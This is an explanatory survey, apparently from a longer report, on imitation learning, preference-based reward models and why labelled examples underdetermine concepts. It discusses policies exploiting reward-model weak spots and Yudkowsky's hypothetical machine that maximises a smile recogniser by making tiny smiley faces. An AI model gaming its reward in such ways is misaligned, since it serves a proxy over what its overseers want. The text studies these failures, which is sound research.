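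The older bound is still correct, because a per-step error rate of e allows p to be as large as Te, which makes T × p equal to T²e. The improvement is in what the same number of demonstrations can guarantee. In the older analysis, n demonstrations guarantee that e is below roughly log(number of candidate policies) / n. Foster and colleagues show that, with a different loss function, n demonstrations keep p below about the same figure. Ignoring constant factors, if the older analysis guarantees an e of at most 0.001, and so an extra cost of at most 10 over 100 steps, the newer one guarantees a p of at most 0.001 and an extra cost of at most 0.1 from the same number of demonstrations.

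The loss function is the logarithmic loss, which sums log(1 / probability the policy gave to the expert's action) over every step. Developers already use it widely, including for language models.

The result requires that one of the candidate policies match the expert exactly and that the policy use the same parameters at every step, as most neural networks do. If no candidate matches the expert, the extra factor of T can return, depending on how one measures the mismatch. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with T² in the worst case, even with live access to the expert.

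Under the same conditions, no method that queries the expert, including DAgger, can improve on cloning for every set of candidate policies. Querying the expert can still help with particular tasks. Foster and colleagues construct one where the expert's first action is very hard to imitate but any mistake is easy to correct on the next step. DAgger only has to learn the correction, not the difficult first action that cloning has to learn.

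Their experiments mostly fit the theory. In a simulated walking task and the Atari game Beamrider, the imitator's shortfall did not grow as the runs got longer. It grew when the task was to close brackets in the right order, which they attribute to the expert's behaviour becoming more complicated as the sequences lengthen. They gave each imitator the same network design as its expert, so a perfect match was always possible, but this can't be done when the expert is a human driver.

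Robots raise a further difficulty, because a steering angle can take any value. An imitator that turns the wheel 12.31 degrees when the expert turned it 12.30 counts as disagreeing, so p is close to 1 on any long run and the bound is useless. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) makes a similar objection to applying the result to continuous control. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, which is far worse than quadratic growth, even if the expert and the system are both smooth and stable. A deviation of a tenth of a millimetre that grows by 10% per step reaches nearly 1.4 metres after 100 steps. These are also worst cases, and the walking task above had continuous actions but showed no such growth.

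### Compounding errors in robots

Many robot policies predict a short sequence of actions and carry out several of them before taking a new observation. A common explanation for why this helps is that making fewer decisions gives errors fewer chances to compound. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on a simulated robot that screws a leg into a table.

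They first wrote a scripted expert whose actions depended only on what the policy could also see. With 100 demonstrations, the policy did best when it carried out four actions between looks, which fits the usual explanation. With 200 or more, it did best when it looked after almost every action. They then added human habits to the script, such as pauses and repeated attempts to line up the leg, and taking more actions between looks helped again. Three rounds of HG-DAgger corrections did not noticeably change this.

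The policy's input was only the last two camera frames, which did not show how long it had already been waiting. When imitating a pause, it therefore sometimes hovered over the table leg until time ran out. The expert relies on memory that the policy lacks, so more labels from the same expert don't fix this failure, even though it looks like a compounding error. Giving the policy a longer history helped. With 1,000 demonstrations, the best long-history policy succeeded 93.2% of the time, against 90.6% for the best two-frame policy.

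De Haan and colleagues found that history made imitators worse, and the amount of data may explain the difference. With only 200 demonstrations from the same script, Zeng and colleagues' long-history policies still did poorly when they took in observations often. History contains both the expert's reasons for acting and traces of the expert's past actions, and a policy probably needs many examples to separate them.

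### Compounding errors in language-model agents

A language-model agent that fixes software bugs may take 80 turns on one problem, reading files and running tests. Its input at each turn includes everything it has done so far, so an early wrong guess about where the bug is stays in its input. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how far two such agents drifted from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the larger expert model they had learned to imitate. They ran each model 50 times on ten problems, converted the history at every turn into a list of numbers, and compared the agents' histories with the expert's. The gap narrowed slightly until about turn 10, widened sharply until turn 30 and then kept widening.

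Foster and colleagues' result depends on the learner being able to match the expert exactly, and a small language model probably can't match a much larger one. Language models otherwise seem to suit the result well, because they choose from a fixed set of tokens and train with the logarithmic loss. An agent that drifts from the expert can still succeed, for example by fixing a bug in a way the expert would not have.

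Lauffer and colleagues adapted DAgger to reduce the drift. The student model starts on a problem, and at a random turn the expert takes over and finishes it. The researchers keep the attempts that pass the software's tests and train the student only on the expert's part. In one example, the student spent 29 turns looking for a bug before the expert took over, found it and fixed it.

Their larger student, with 32 billion parameters, initially solved 31.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Training on 3,000 complete expert attempts raised this to 36.0%, and training on 2,000 complete attempts plus 961 of the mixed ones raised it to 40.0%. The difference of 20 problems between the last two results could be partly luck. When they also trained the student on its own part of the mixed attempts, it solved only 31.8%. The method lacks DAgger's guarantee, because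 after the switch the expert's actions again determine which situations arise.

*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) gives two reasons why the original DAgger is poorly suited to these agents. DAgger requires the expert to correct every step, although many steps can be judged only later, when a test fails or the task ends. It also treats the expert's labels as correct, but a teacher model makes mistakes. The paper's method, SCoRe, instead finds the first error in the student's attempt, restarts from there and filters out the teacher's errors. SCoRe still depends on identifying the first error correctly.

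## How preference comparisons become a reward model

Imitation requires an expert who can do the task, but people can often judge work they couldn't produce. A patient who couldn't write a good explanation of warfarin's risks may know which of two explanations is clearer. Comparisons also avoid the problem that one person's four out of five is another's three. Chatbot developers therefore often collect people's choices between responses and use them to train a reward model, in four steps.

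1. A language model writes two or more responses to each of many prompts.
2. People compare the responses in pairs and choose the better one.
3. The builders fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and one response and outputs a number, so that chosen responses tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones.
4. They use the numbers to select among new responses or to train a policy.

In the third step, builders usually take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number.

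### Fitting the scores

The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, connects scores to choices. If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a person will choose A is

P(A chosen) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Suppose response A warns a patient on warfarin about ibuprofen and daily paracetamol, while response B mentions only ibuprofen. The reward model currently scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2. Since exp(1.2) = 3.32 and exp(0.2) = 1.22, the predicted probability that a person chooses A is 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.22), or 73%.

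Training adjusts the reward model to minimise this loss, averaged over all the labelled pairs:

loss = −ln P(chosen response wins) = ln(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))

The loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.31 if the person chose A and −ln 0.269 = 1.31 if they chose B. Each vote changes the gap between the scores in proportion to the probability the model gave the opposite choice, so a vote for A widens the gap in proportion to 0.27 and a vote for B narrows it in proportion to 0.73. If 100 people compare the responses and 73 choose A, the total widening is proportional to 73 × 0.27 and the total narrowing to 27 × 0.73. Both products are 19.7, so the changes cancel and the gap stays at 1.

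The gap therefore depends on the share of people who prefer A, not on how much better A is. If 95% of people vote against a response because of an ugly typo, the fitted gap is ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.9. If only 60% vote against one with a dangerous error about a drug, because the others missed it, the gap is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.4.

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both scores in the example leaves it at 73%. Because people compare responses to the same prompt, the builders could add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing any prediction. A score of 3 for a medical answer and 2 for a poem therefore doesn't show that the medical answer is better, and a positive score doesn't show that a response is acceptable. As *Preference learning in shades of gray* points out, both responses in a pair may be flawed, and the label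 records only which one somebody preferred.

The formula also assumes that preferences are consistent. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, A must lead C by 2, so 88% of people should choose A over C. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can fit their choices.

The simplest use of the scores is best-of-N sampling, in which a policy writes N responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that the algorithm maximises

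average score − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Neither use depends on the arbitrary constant for each prompt, because adding the same number to every response changes neither which one comes first nor how far each is above the average.

Paul Christiano and colleagues brought this approach to deep learning in 2017. They had people compare short clips of an agent's behaviour in Atari games and simulated robotics. Nisan Stiennon and colleagues applied it to text summarisation in 2020, and in 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues used it to train InstructGPT to follow general instructions. They first trained the language model to imitate human demonstrations, then fitted a reward model to human rankings and trained the language model against it. This sequence became the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

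### Implicit rewards

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. It relies on a fact about the objective above. For any reward r, the policy that maximises the objective gives each response y the probability

policy(y) = start(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where start(y) is the response's probability under the starting model and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities for the prompt add up to 1. Rearranging gives

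r(y) = β × ln(policy(y) / start(y)) + β × ln Z

The last term is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. DPO puts what remains, β × ln(policy(y) / start(y)), into the Bradley–Terry loss and adjusts the policy directly. This quantity, called the policy's implicit reward, is high for responses that training has made more likely.

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the chosen response four times as likely as before and the rejected one half as likely. Their implicit rewards are 0.1 × ln 4 = 0.14 and 0.1 × ln 0.5 = −0.07, so the predicted probability that the chosen response is preferred is only 55%. To reach 73%, the chosen response's probability would have to rise about 22,000-fold relative to the rejected one's. If the chosen response has 200 tokens, making each token about 5% more likely would produce that rise.

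DPO is simpler than reinforcement learning, but it doesn't produce a separate scorer that developers can inspect or reuse to filter data. They can use the implicit reward as a scorer, but *RewardBench* (2024), an early test suite for reward models, found that DPO models did worse on established preference test sets than classifiers trained for scoring, and that their performance varied more.

Basic DPO also learns from a fixed set of pairs, so, as with behavioural cloning, the labels may not cover what the new policy does. Online DPO repeatedly draws new pairs from the current policy, but a person or an automated system then has to label them.

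### Language models as judges

A developer can also ask a general language model which of two responses is better, a method called "LLM-as-a-judge". This needs no new human labels, although human preferences may have shaped the model's earlier training. Developers train a generative reward model on labelled comparisons, as they do a scalar reward model, but it gives its verdict as text, sometimes after writing out its reasoning. The verdict can depend on which response comes first, so careful users ask again with the order swapped.

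Neither scalar reward models nor language-model judges are always more accurate. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a scalar model with eight billion parameters averaged 84.1%, against 79.5% for Google's much larger general model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini did better on mathematics (89.8% against 77.6%), while the scalar model did better at spotting answers that strayed from the question (98.4% against 80.5%). On the hard prompts in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, a panel of language-model judges correctly predicted which of two responses a user had voted for 68.6% of the time, against 66.6% for the best scalar model.

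Language-model judges can also be more decisive than people. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) had four of them and a small group of non-expert human annotators compare a trained policy with its starting model. The four judges preferred the trained policy in 56.7% to 62.0% of cases. The human majority also favoured the trained policy, but preferred it in only 50.7% of cases and the starting model in 8.7%, which leaves about 41% as ties.

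Developers in 2026 use several of these methods. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses reinforcement learning against a scalar reward model, with a length penalty. Its developers chose this over offline DPO so that the scores would apply to the policy's own responses. They took 75,815 prompts from a well-known human preference dataset but did not train on its labels, so the ready-made reward model supplied all the judgements. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses a generative reward model to compare responses in a tournament that eliminates each response after two losses, then converts final rank into reward. With eight responses, first place earns 1, third place 0.71 and last place 0. In *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), a model writes a list of criteria for each query, and the rewards come from that list.

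### Disagreement among labellers

The usual test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the response a person chose. Disagreement between people limits this accuracy. If 73% of people prefer A to B, a model that always picks A will match a randomly chosen person's label 73% of the time, and no model can do better on that pair. If people split 95 to 5 on half of the pairs in a test set and 60 to 40 on the other half, the ceiling is 77.5%.

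The 68.6% in Frick and colleagues' test may therefore be closer to the highest achievable score than it looks, but one vote per pair isn't enough to determine what that score is. Always picking the longer response scored 59.8% on the same prompts, slightly more than a reward model with 340 billion parameters.

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, examined a reward model trained on 160,800 human comparisons of chatbot responses. Its scores contradicted the human label on 26% of these training pairs. The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo label each response as helpful or harmless, and worked out which response in each pair it favoured. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly both before and after training on the dataset, and on 34% of the pairs that the reward model ranked wrongly both times. This suggests that many of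 the errors involve ambiguous or mistaken labels, although the two models could also share a bias that people lack.

However, accuracy can plateau below the limit set by disagreement among people. *Preference learning in shades of gray* fitted ten language models to the same dataset, and none reached a ROC-AUC of 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers also gave the models the response's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal and how similar it was to the prompt, the best score rose to 0.84. All four features can be calculated from text the models already had, so at least part of the earlier shortfall came from the models and not from disagreement among people.

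### Which pairs a model gets wrong

Pairwise accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, whatever its consequences. Suppose a policy writes 16 responses to a prompt, which form 120 pairs. One reward model ranks them correctly except that it puts the worst response first. It gets 15 pairs wrong, so its accuracy is 87.5%, and best-of-16 sampling with this model picks the worst response. Another model ranks the ten best responses correctly but reverses the order of the six worst. Its accuracy is also 87.5%, but best-of-16 sampling with it picks the best response.

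In reinforcement learning, the effect of an error also depends on the policy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed a simplified case with one prompt and exact calculations instead of sampling. In this case, training pushes each response up or down in proportion to its current probability multiplied by how far its score is above or below the policy's average. Errors about very unlikely responses therefore have little effect. The exact score of a bad response usually doesn't matter either, as long as it is below the average.

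Some reward model errors help the policy find the best response. In one of their simulations, an excellent response is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and a group of bad ones −1. If the policy gives them probabilities of 1%, 30% and 69%, the average reward is −0.44. The push on the excellent response is its probability times its margin over the average, or 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014. The push on the mediocre one is 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372, about 26 times as strong. The policy soon writes the mediocre response almost every time and can keep doing so for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1, the average falls to −0.98. Only the excellent response then has a positive push, so the policy moves straight towards it.

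Shang and colleagues used this analysis to define a modified accuracy, which does not count a wrong ranking as an error if the rejected response still scores below the policy's average. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and measured the improvement with another reward model, which they treated as ground truth. The modified accuracy usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

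### Benchmark scores and trained policies

Training a policy with every candidate reward model takes a lot of compute, so developers want a less demanding test that predicts the result. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark intended as such a test, Preference Proxy Evaluations. One part contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare responses from two anonymous models. The other contains 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, and 32 responses to each.

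To see which measures predicted real results, the researchers had nine reward models each score the same 128,000 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They used each reward model's scores to build a set of chosen and rejected responses, then trained a copy of Llama on each set with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models without knowing which was which.

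The best policy scored 1,216 and the worst 1,172. On the usual scale for such ratings, that gap means the best would beat the worst about 56% of the time. The original Llama scored 1,178, above four of the nine trained policies, though by less than the margin of error. Accuracy on human votes was the best predictor of the policies' scores, and the strongest overall correlation was 0.77. It rose to 0.80 when the researchers gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak spot. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results.

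With only nine policies, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers had picked the best of many measures. They also note that they tested one base model and one training method.

Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to be harder than the first version, and leading models scored 20 or more points lower on it. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unreleased questions from real users. For most prompts, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. A separate set has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". On these, a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one and give the right answers similar scores.

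Benchmark scores predicted performance in best-of-N sampling well, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models. Malik and colleagues used each model to choose among 16 responses to questions in mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other areas.

The link between a reward model's benchmark score and the policy's performance was much weaker for PPO. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Very poor reward models gave worse policies, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised that average to about 60. Some high-scoring reward models helped much less, because they were built from a different base model than the policy's or trained on different prompts. The researchers therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model, instead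 of using the finished reward model.

One likely reason for the difference is that best-of-N sampling leaves the policy unchanged, so the reward model keeps scoring the same kind of response. This was also true in Frick and colleagues' experiment, where every response came from the original Llama. PPO changes the policy during training, so accuracy on a fixed test is a weaker guide to how well the reward model judges later responses.

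Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that a more accurate reward model can produce a worse policy. They trained a large model on Reddit votes to predict which of two stories readers preferred, and treated its verdicts as the truth. Then they trained smaller generative reward models to reproduce those verdicts, some giving only a verdict and others reasoning first. The reasoning models were more accurate on held-out stories at every size. But when they used both kinds to train story-writing policies with online DPO, the verdict-only models produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. Within a single training run, a reasoning model saved at 79.2% accuracy was also more useful for training a policy than a later version at 82.3%.

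"Better" here means rated better by the large model, which also gave only verdicts and may have shared the smaller verdict-only models' preferences. When a different language model compared 80 pairs of stories, it picked the one from the verdict-only side 42 times, close to an even split. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the supposedly better policy began with the same line.

Researchers still test most new reward models for accuracy on fixed sets of examples. *RM-OPD* (2026) uses eight public test suites with 35,184 examples in total. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes one of these, RM-Bench, which pairs a strong response containing a deliberate error with a weaker response in a more polished style, so that a model that rewards style over substance will fail.

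Other researchers are looking for tests that predict training results better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether a reward model can follow an individual user's preferences, and reports that its scores track results from both best-of-N sampling and PPO more closely than other benchmarks' scores do. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling conversations, reports a rank correlation of 0.70 with best-of-N results, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. That difference is small, and PRMB measured quality by similarity to a counsellor's reference reply.

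*R-Align* (2026) scores a generative reward model's judgement as correct only if both the verdict and the reasoning are sound. On one dataset, this score had a correlation of 0.947 with the quality of the trained policies, compared with 0.366 for accuracy alone. All the reward models in that comparison had accuracies between 73% and 76%, so there was little variation in accuracy to distinguish them.

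## Why labelled examples do not settle what the concept is

A reward model can rank every labelled pair correctly and still have learned something other than what the labellers had in mind. The best-known argument for this concerns smiles. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building machines whose basic emotion would be love for all people. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Their builders would then use what these machines had learned as the fixed goal of far more intelligent machines, which would gain reward when people were happy and lose it when they were not. In chatbot terms, the recogniser is a reward model and the intelligent machine is a policy trained against it.

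In his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that this plan would go badly wrong, and that a machine with such a goal might fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces made of molecules. His argument has four premises.

1. Many concepts fit any finite set of labels.
2. Which of those concepts a machine learns depends on how it generalises from examples.
3. Which of them is right depends on what the labellers value.
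4. Some new cases raise considerations that played no part in the old labels, so the labels hold no information about them.

If these claims are true, a recogniser can be perfect on photographs of people and still classify something new in a way nobody wants. Yudkowsky uses "magical category" to mean a simple word, such as "happy" or "good", that people expect to convey everything they want from a machine.

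### Counting the concepts that fit

Suppose a learner represents each object by three yes-or-no features: whether the object has an upturned mouth, whether it is alive, and whether it is at least as big as an adult's head. That gives eight possible inputs, and people have labelled five of them.

| Input | Upturned mouth | Alive | Big | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling adult | yes | yes | yes | smile |
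| Frowning adult | no | yes | yes | not a smile |
| Kitten | no | yes | no | not a smile |
| Parked car | no | no | yes | not a smile |
| Toy boat | no | no | no | not a smile |
| Smiling baby | yes | yes | no | none |
| Smiling statue | yes | no | yes | none |
| Tiny smiley face | yes | no | no | none |

A concept assigns "yes" or "no" to each of the eight inputs, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible concepts. The labels fix five of the answers, which leaves 2³ = 8 concepts, one for each way of answering the last three rows. The tiny smiley face is a smile under four of these and not under the other four. A learner that started with equal probability on all 256 concepts would therefore learn nothing about the smiley face from the five labels.

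To get further, the learner must favour some concepts over others before it is given the labels. Researchers call this preference its inductive bias. Suppose it considers only rules that, for each feature, require a "yes", require a "no" or ignore the feature. There are 3³ = 27 such rules, and four fit the labels: "upturned mouth", "upturned mouth and alive", "upturned mouth and big", and all three. A learner that prefers the shortest rule will select "upturned mouth" and classify the statue and the smiley face as smiles. Most people would want "upturned mouth and alive", which excludes both but includes the baby, but the two rules fit the five labels equally well.

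The numbers become enormous for real inputs. Yudkowsky considers black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels. There are 2^65,536 such images, and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles.

Well-chosen questions can reduce the possibilities quickly. In the example, asking about the statue eliminates two of the four rules, and asking about the baby then leaves one. This strategy is called active learning, and *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* describes when it fails. If the candidates include the right concept and many variants that each differ from it on a single input, no question can eliminate more than one of the variants. Active learning also requires the right concept to be among the candidates. A learner could instead receive a correction after every mistake. For some sets of candidates this limits the total number of mistakes, but one of those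 mistakes could still come at a decision that matters enormously.

The counting argument is correct, but it proves little by itself because it applies equally to every classifier that works. A huge number of possible concepts also fit a spam filter's training examples, yet spam filters still sort new messages well. How much the argument matters in practice depends on which concepts classifiers tend to learn.

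### The tank story

Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with a story about the US Army, which wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each set, and it classified all the remaining photographs correctly. In the Pentagon's tests, however, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Testing on the held-out photographs couldn't reveal this, because they had the same weather pattern as the training set.

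Yudkowsky says he never found an original source and that the story may not be true. The essayist Gwern collected many versions in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and concluded that it probably never happened. None of the versions leads back to a report of the experiment. Depending on the version, the tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood, and the network has learned to detect clouds, shadows, the time of day or a difference in film processing. One of the earliest printed versions, from 1992, puts the tanks in sunshine and calls the story a "legend".

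Gwern found two events that may have inspired the tank story. In the early 1960s, Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall built a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, and his group had been using a processing step that removes overall brightness. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote in 2013 that he had suggested, after a talk on detecting tanks about fifty years earlier, that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Gwern thinks people retold Fredkin's suggestion as a finding. That is plausible, but it relies on a fifty-year-old memory, and nobody has confirmed whose talk Fredkin heard.

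A similar legend may have started with a 2016 experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, to see whether people would notice the problem. By 2017, someone online was presenting the flaw as unintentional.

There are better-documented examples of shortcut features, which predict the label in the training data but aren't what the label is about. One skin cancer classifier relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. Gwern also cites a comparison of two kinds of classifier on the same photographs. The older kind identified horses by a copyright watermark, while a neural network used the horse itself. The network may still have identified aeroplanes partly by the sky behind them. The comparison directly supports Yudkowsky's second premise, because the two classifiers learned different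 concepts from the same labels.

Gwern argues that such biases usually reduce a classifier's accuracy without eliminating it. The exact failure in the story is also unlikely today, because developers routinely vary the brightness of training images and usually start from a network already trained on a million varied photographs.

### Models that tie on held-out data

The ink around a lesion records a doctor's suspicion, which may be based on facts that the photograph doesn't show. The most accurate classifier for those photographs therefore has to use the ink, and retraining it would produce the same fault. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues describe a different problem, in which a classifier with a sound concept would score just as well as one with a faulty concept. They call a training procedure underspecified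 if it could return many different models with nearly equal held-out accuracy. Something arbitrary, such as the random numbers that set a network's starting weights, then determines which model the builders get.

One of their examples is a standard model of epidemics. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D per day, where β is how many people each patient infects per day and D is how many days a patient stays infectious. A rate of 0.1 fits both β = 0.2 with D = 10 and β = 0.6 with D = 2. In a city of a million people, the first pair predicts a peak of about 153,000 people infected at once, and the second about 15,000. Even perfectly accurate early case counts can't show which pair is right.

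D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in neural networks by training many copies that differed only in such random choices. Fifty copies of a common image classifier averaged 75.9% on held-out photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary held-out photographs did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones.

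However, underspecification explains only the differences between copies. The average fall of 56 points was far larger than those differences and affected all the copies. On brightened photographs, the standard deviation across copies was only 0.3 points.

Researchers trained ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease. The copies' results varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Two copies had almost identical calibration on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic with the new camera could not have used the usual test results to choose between them.

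Another test used 100 copies of a learned proxy for people's ratings of how similar two sentences are. Every copy's scores correlated with the human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then measured whether each copy rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. They compared the results with the share of women in each profession. The correlation was about 0.3 for some copies and 0.7 for others. All the copies had picked up some association between gender and work, but the human ratings did little to determine how strong it was.

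Even weighted sums can be underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 formulas that predict pressure inside the eye from a person's genes. Many genetic variants are so closely correlated that a formula can use either of two with almost the same result. The formulas did about equally well on British people who were not in the training set, but their accuracy varied widely on people from other backgrounds. The correlation between a formula's accuracy rank in one group and in the other was only 0.135. Dawes's random weights worked because each cue kept predicting in the same direction, whereas a variant that is only correlated with the one that affects eye pressure may lose that correlation in another population.

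### Essay graders and nonsense

Two very different concepts can fit the same human marks, as automated essay scoring shows. Les Perelman, a critic of these systems, helped to expose this with BABEL, a program that turns three keywords into a grammatical but meaningless essay. A sample in his *BABEL Generator* includes the question "Why is imaginativeness so pulverous to happenstance?" He submitted such essays to e-rater, which the Educational Testing Service uses on essays for the Graduate Record Examination, an American test for admission to graduate school. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020) reports that e-rater consistently gave them five or six out of six. Another commercial program gave one of them 5.4 out of six, according to Business Insider's *This Software Can Write A Grade-A College Paper*.

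Such programs can look very good on ordinary essays. Business Insider also describes a 2012 University of Akron study that found little difference between human and machine marks over large batches. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, an article about Perelman's program, explains how both results can be true. The engines use numerical stand-ins for the quality of writing instead of measuring it directly. A commentary from NEPC, an education policy centre, says that in a later round of tests e-rater favoured long essays, long paragraphs and long, uncommon words. In essays by real students, these features probably tend to accompany good writing. If the people who marked the training essays never saw fluent nonsense with all the same features, the engine could not learn from their marks that such nonsense was bad.

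ETS researchers, including Michael Flor, expected that BABEL essays might unfairly receive high scores, and they developed a filter to identify them. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* argues that the filter is unnecessary because students can't use the generator in an exam. But students can add the features that the engine rewards to any essay, even an incoherent one, and a filter for BABEL's particular kind of nonsense would not prevent this.

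Neural graders that learn their own features have had similar trouble. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism* (2020) describes a BABEL essay that received 22 out of 30 from one neural grader and 18 from another. Both scores are lower than e-rater's near-perfect ones, but they are still high for an essay that means nothing. In the second grader, rare words such as "legerdemain" and "propinquity" lowered the score, while common ones such as "celebration" raised it.

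*Transformer-based Joint Modelling for Automatic Essay Scoring and Off-Topic Detection* (2024) presents a newer grader that also learns to detect irrelevant answers. The grader separates BABEL essays from real ones effectively, but has more difficulty with answers padded with a very large number of sentences from speeches. These tests did not use the Texas engine, so they don't show how that engine would score nonsense.

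### Which features reward models pick up

In their 2025 study of a reward model, Revel and colleagues separated the features its builders wanted it to reward from those it might have learned to reward by accident. GPT-4 Turbo tagged each response for 19 features. The two intended features were helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17 included eloquence and a positive tone. The researchers then used regression to estimate how many points each feature added to a response's score when the others stayed the same.

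In an earlier version of the model, which had not yet been trained on the human comparisons, being harmless lowered a response's score by 0.85 points. After that training, it raised the score by 2.09 points, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 points to 0.81. The labels had therefore moved the model a long way towards the intended concept, but eloquence still raised a response's score.

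Features such as eloquence and helpfulness often occur together, so a regression can't prove which of them the model responds to. The researchers also tested this more directly by rewriting responses in a more positive tone, which often made the model's rankings agree less with the human choices. The model had only 435 million parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to the much larger reward models that developers use now. The models in *Preference learning in shades of gray* had the opposite problem of making too little use of length and toxicity.

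Whether eloquence is a shortcut depends on what people want from a chatbot. Someone who needs a wedding speech may want eloquence most, while a patient asking about warfarin may not care about it. Revel and colleagues decided which features counted as accidental, and they couldn't have determined this from their data.

### Telling things apart and classifying them

Hibbard (2006) found the smiley-face example absurd. His *Reply to AIRisk* responds to an earlier version of the argument, in a draft chapter by Yudkowsky. He pointed out that even simple neural networks can learn to distinguish tiny smiley faces from human faces. He wrote that Yudkowsky was assuming a machine could be intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet too stupid to tell a drawing from a person.

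Yudkowsky answers that telling two things apart is different from classifying them. Two images can be told apart if a single pixel differs, but images don't come with an extra pixel that marks them as smiles. Somebody sorting artworks would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, knowing that she is only paint, because they are using "smile" for a different purpose from Hibbard's.

This answer is right that a more capable machine can make finer distinctions, but that ability doesn't determine which distinctions should affect its goal. In the toy example, the learner could detect that the smiley face was neither alive nor big, and "upturned mouth" still fitted all its labels. If a machine's goal is to increase the recogniser's output, it can distinguish a smiley face from a person, but making more smiley faces would still serve that goal.

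Hibbard's reply shows that builders could add drawings to the training set with the label "not a smile", but they would also have to think of statues, dolls and whatever else the machine might make. Alternatively, the machine could measure how much a drawing differs from its training examples and leave it out if it differs too much, which is the idea behind conservative concepts. Yudkowsky's answer doesn't rule this out.

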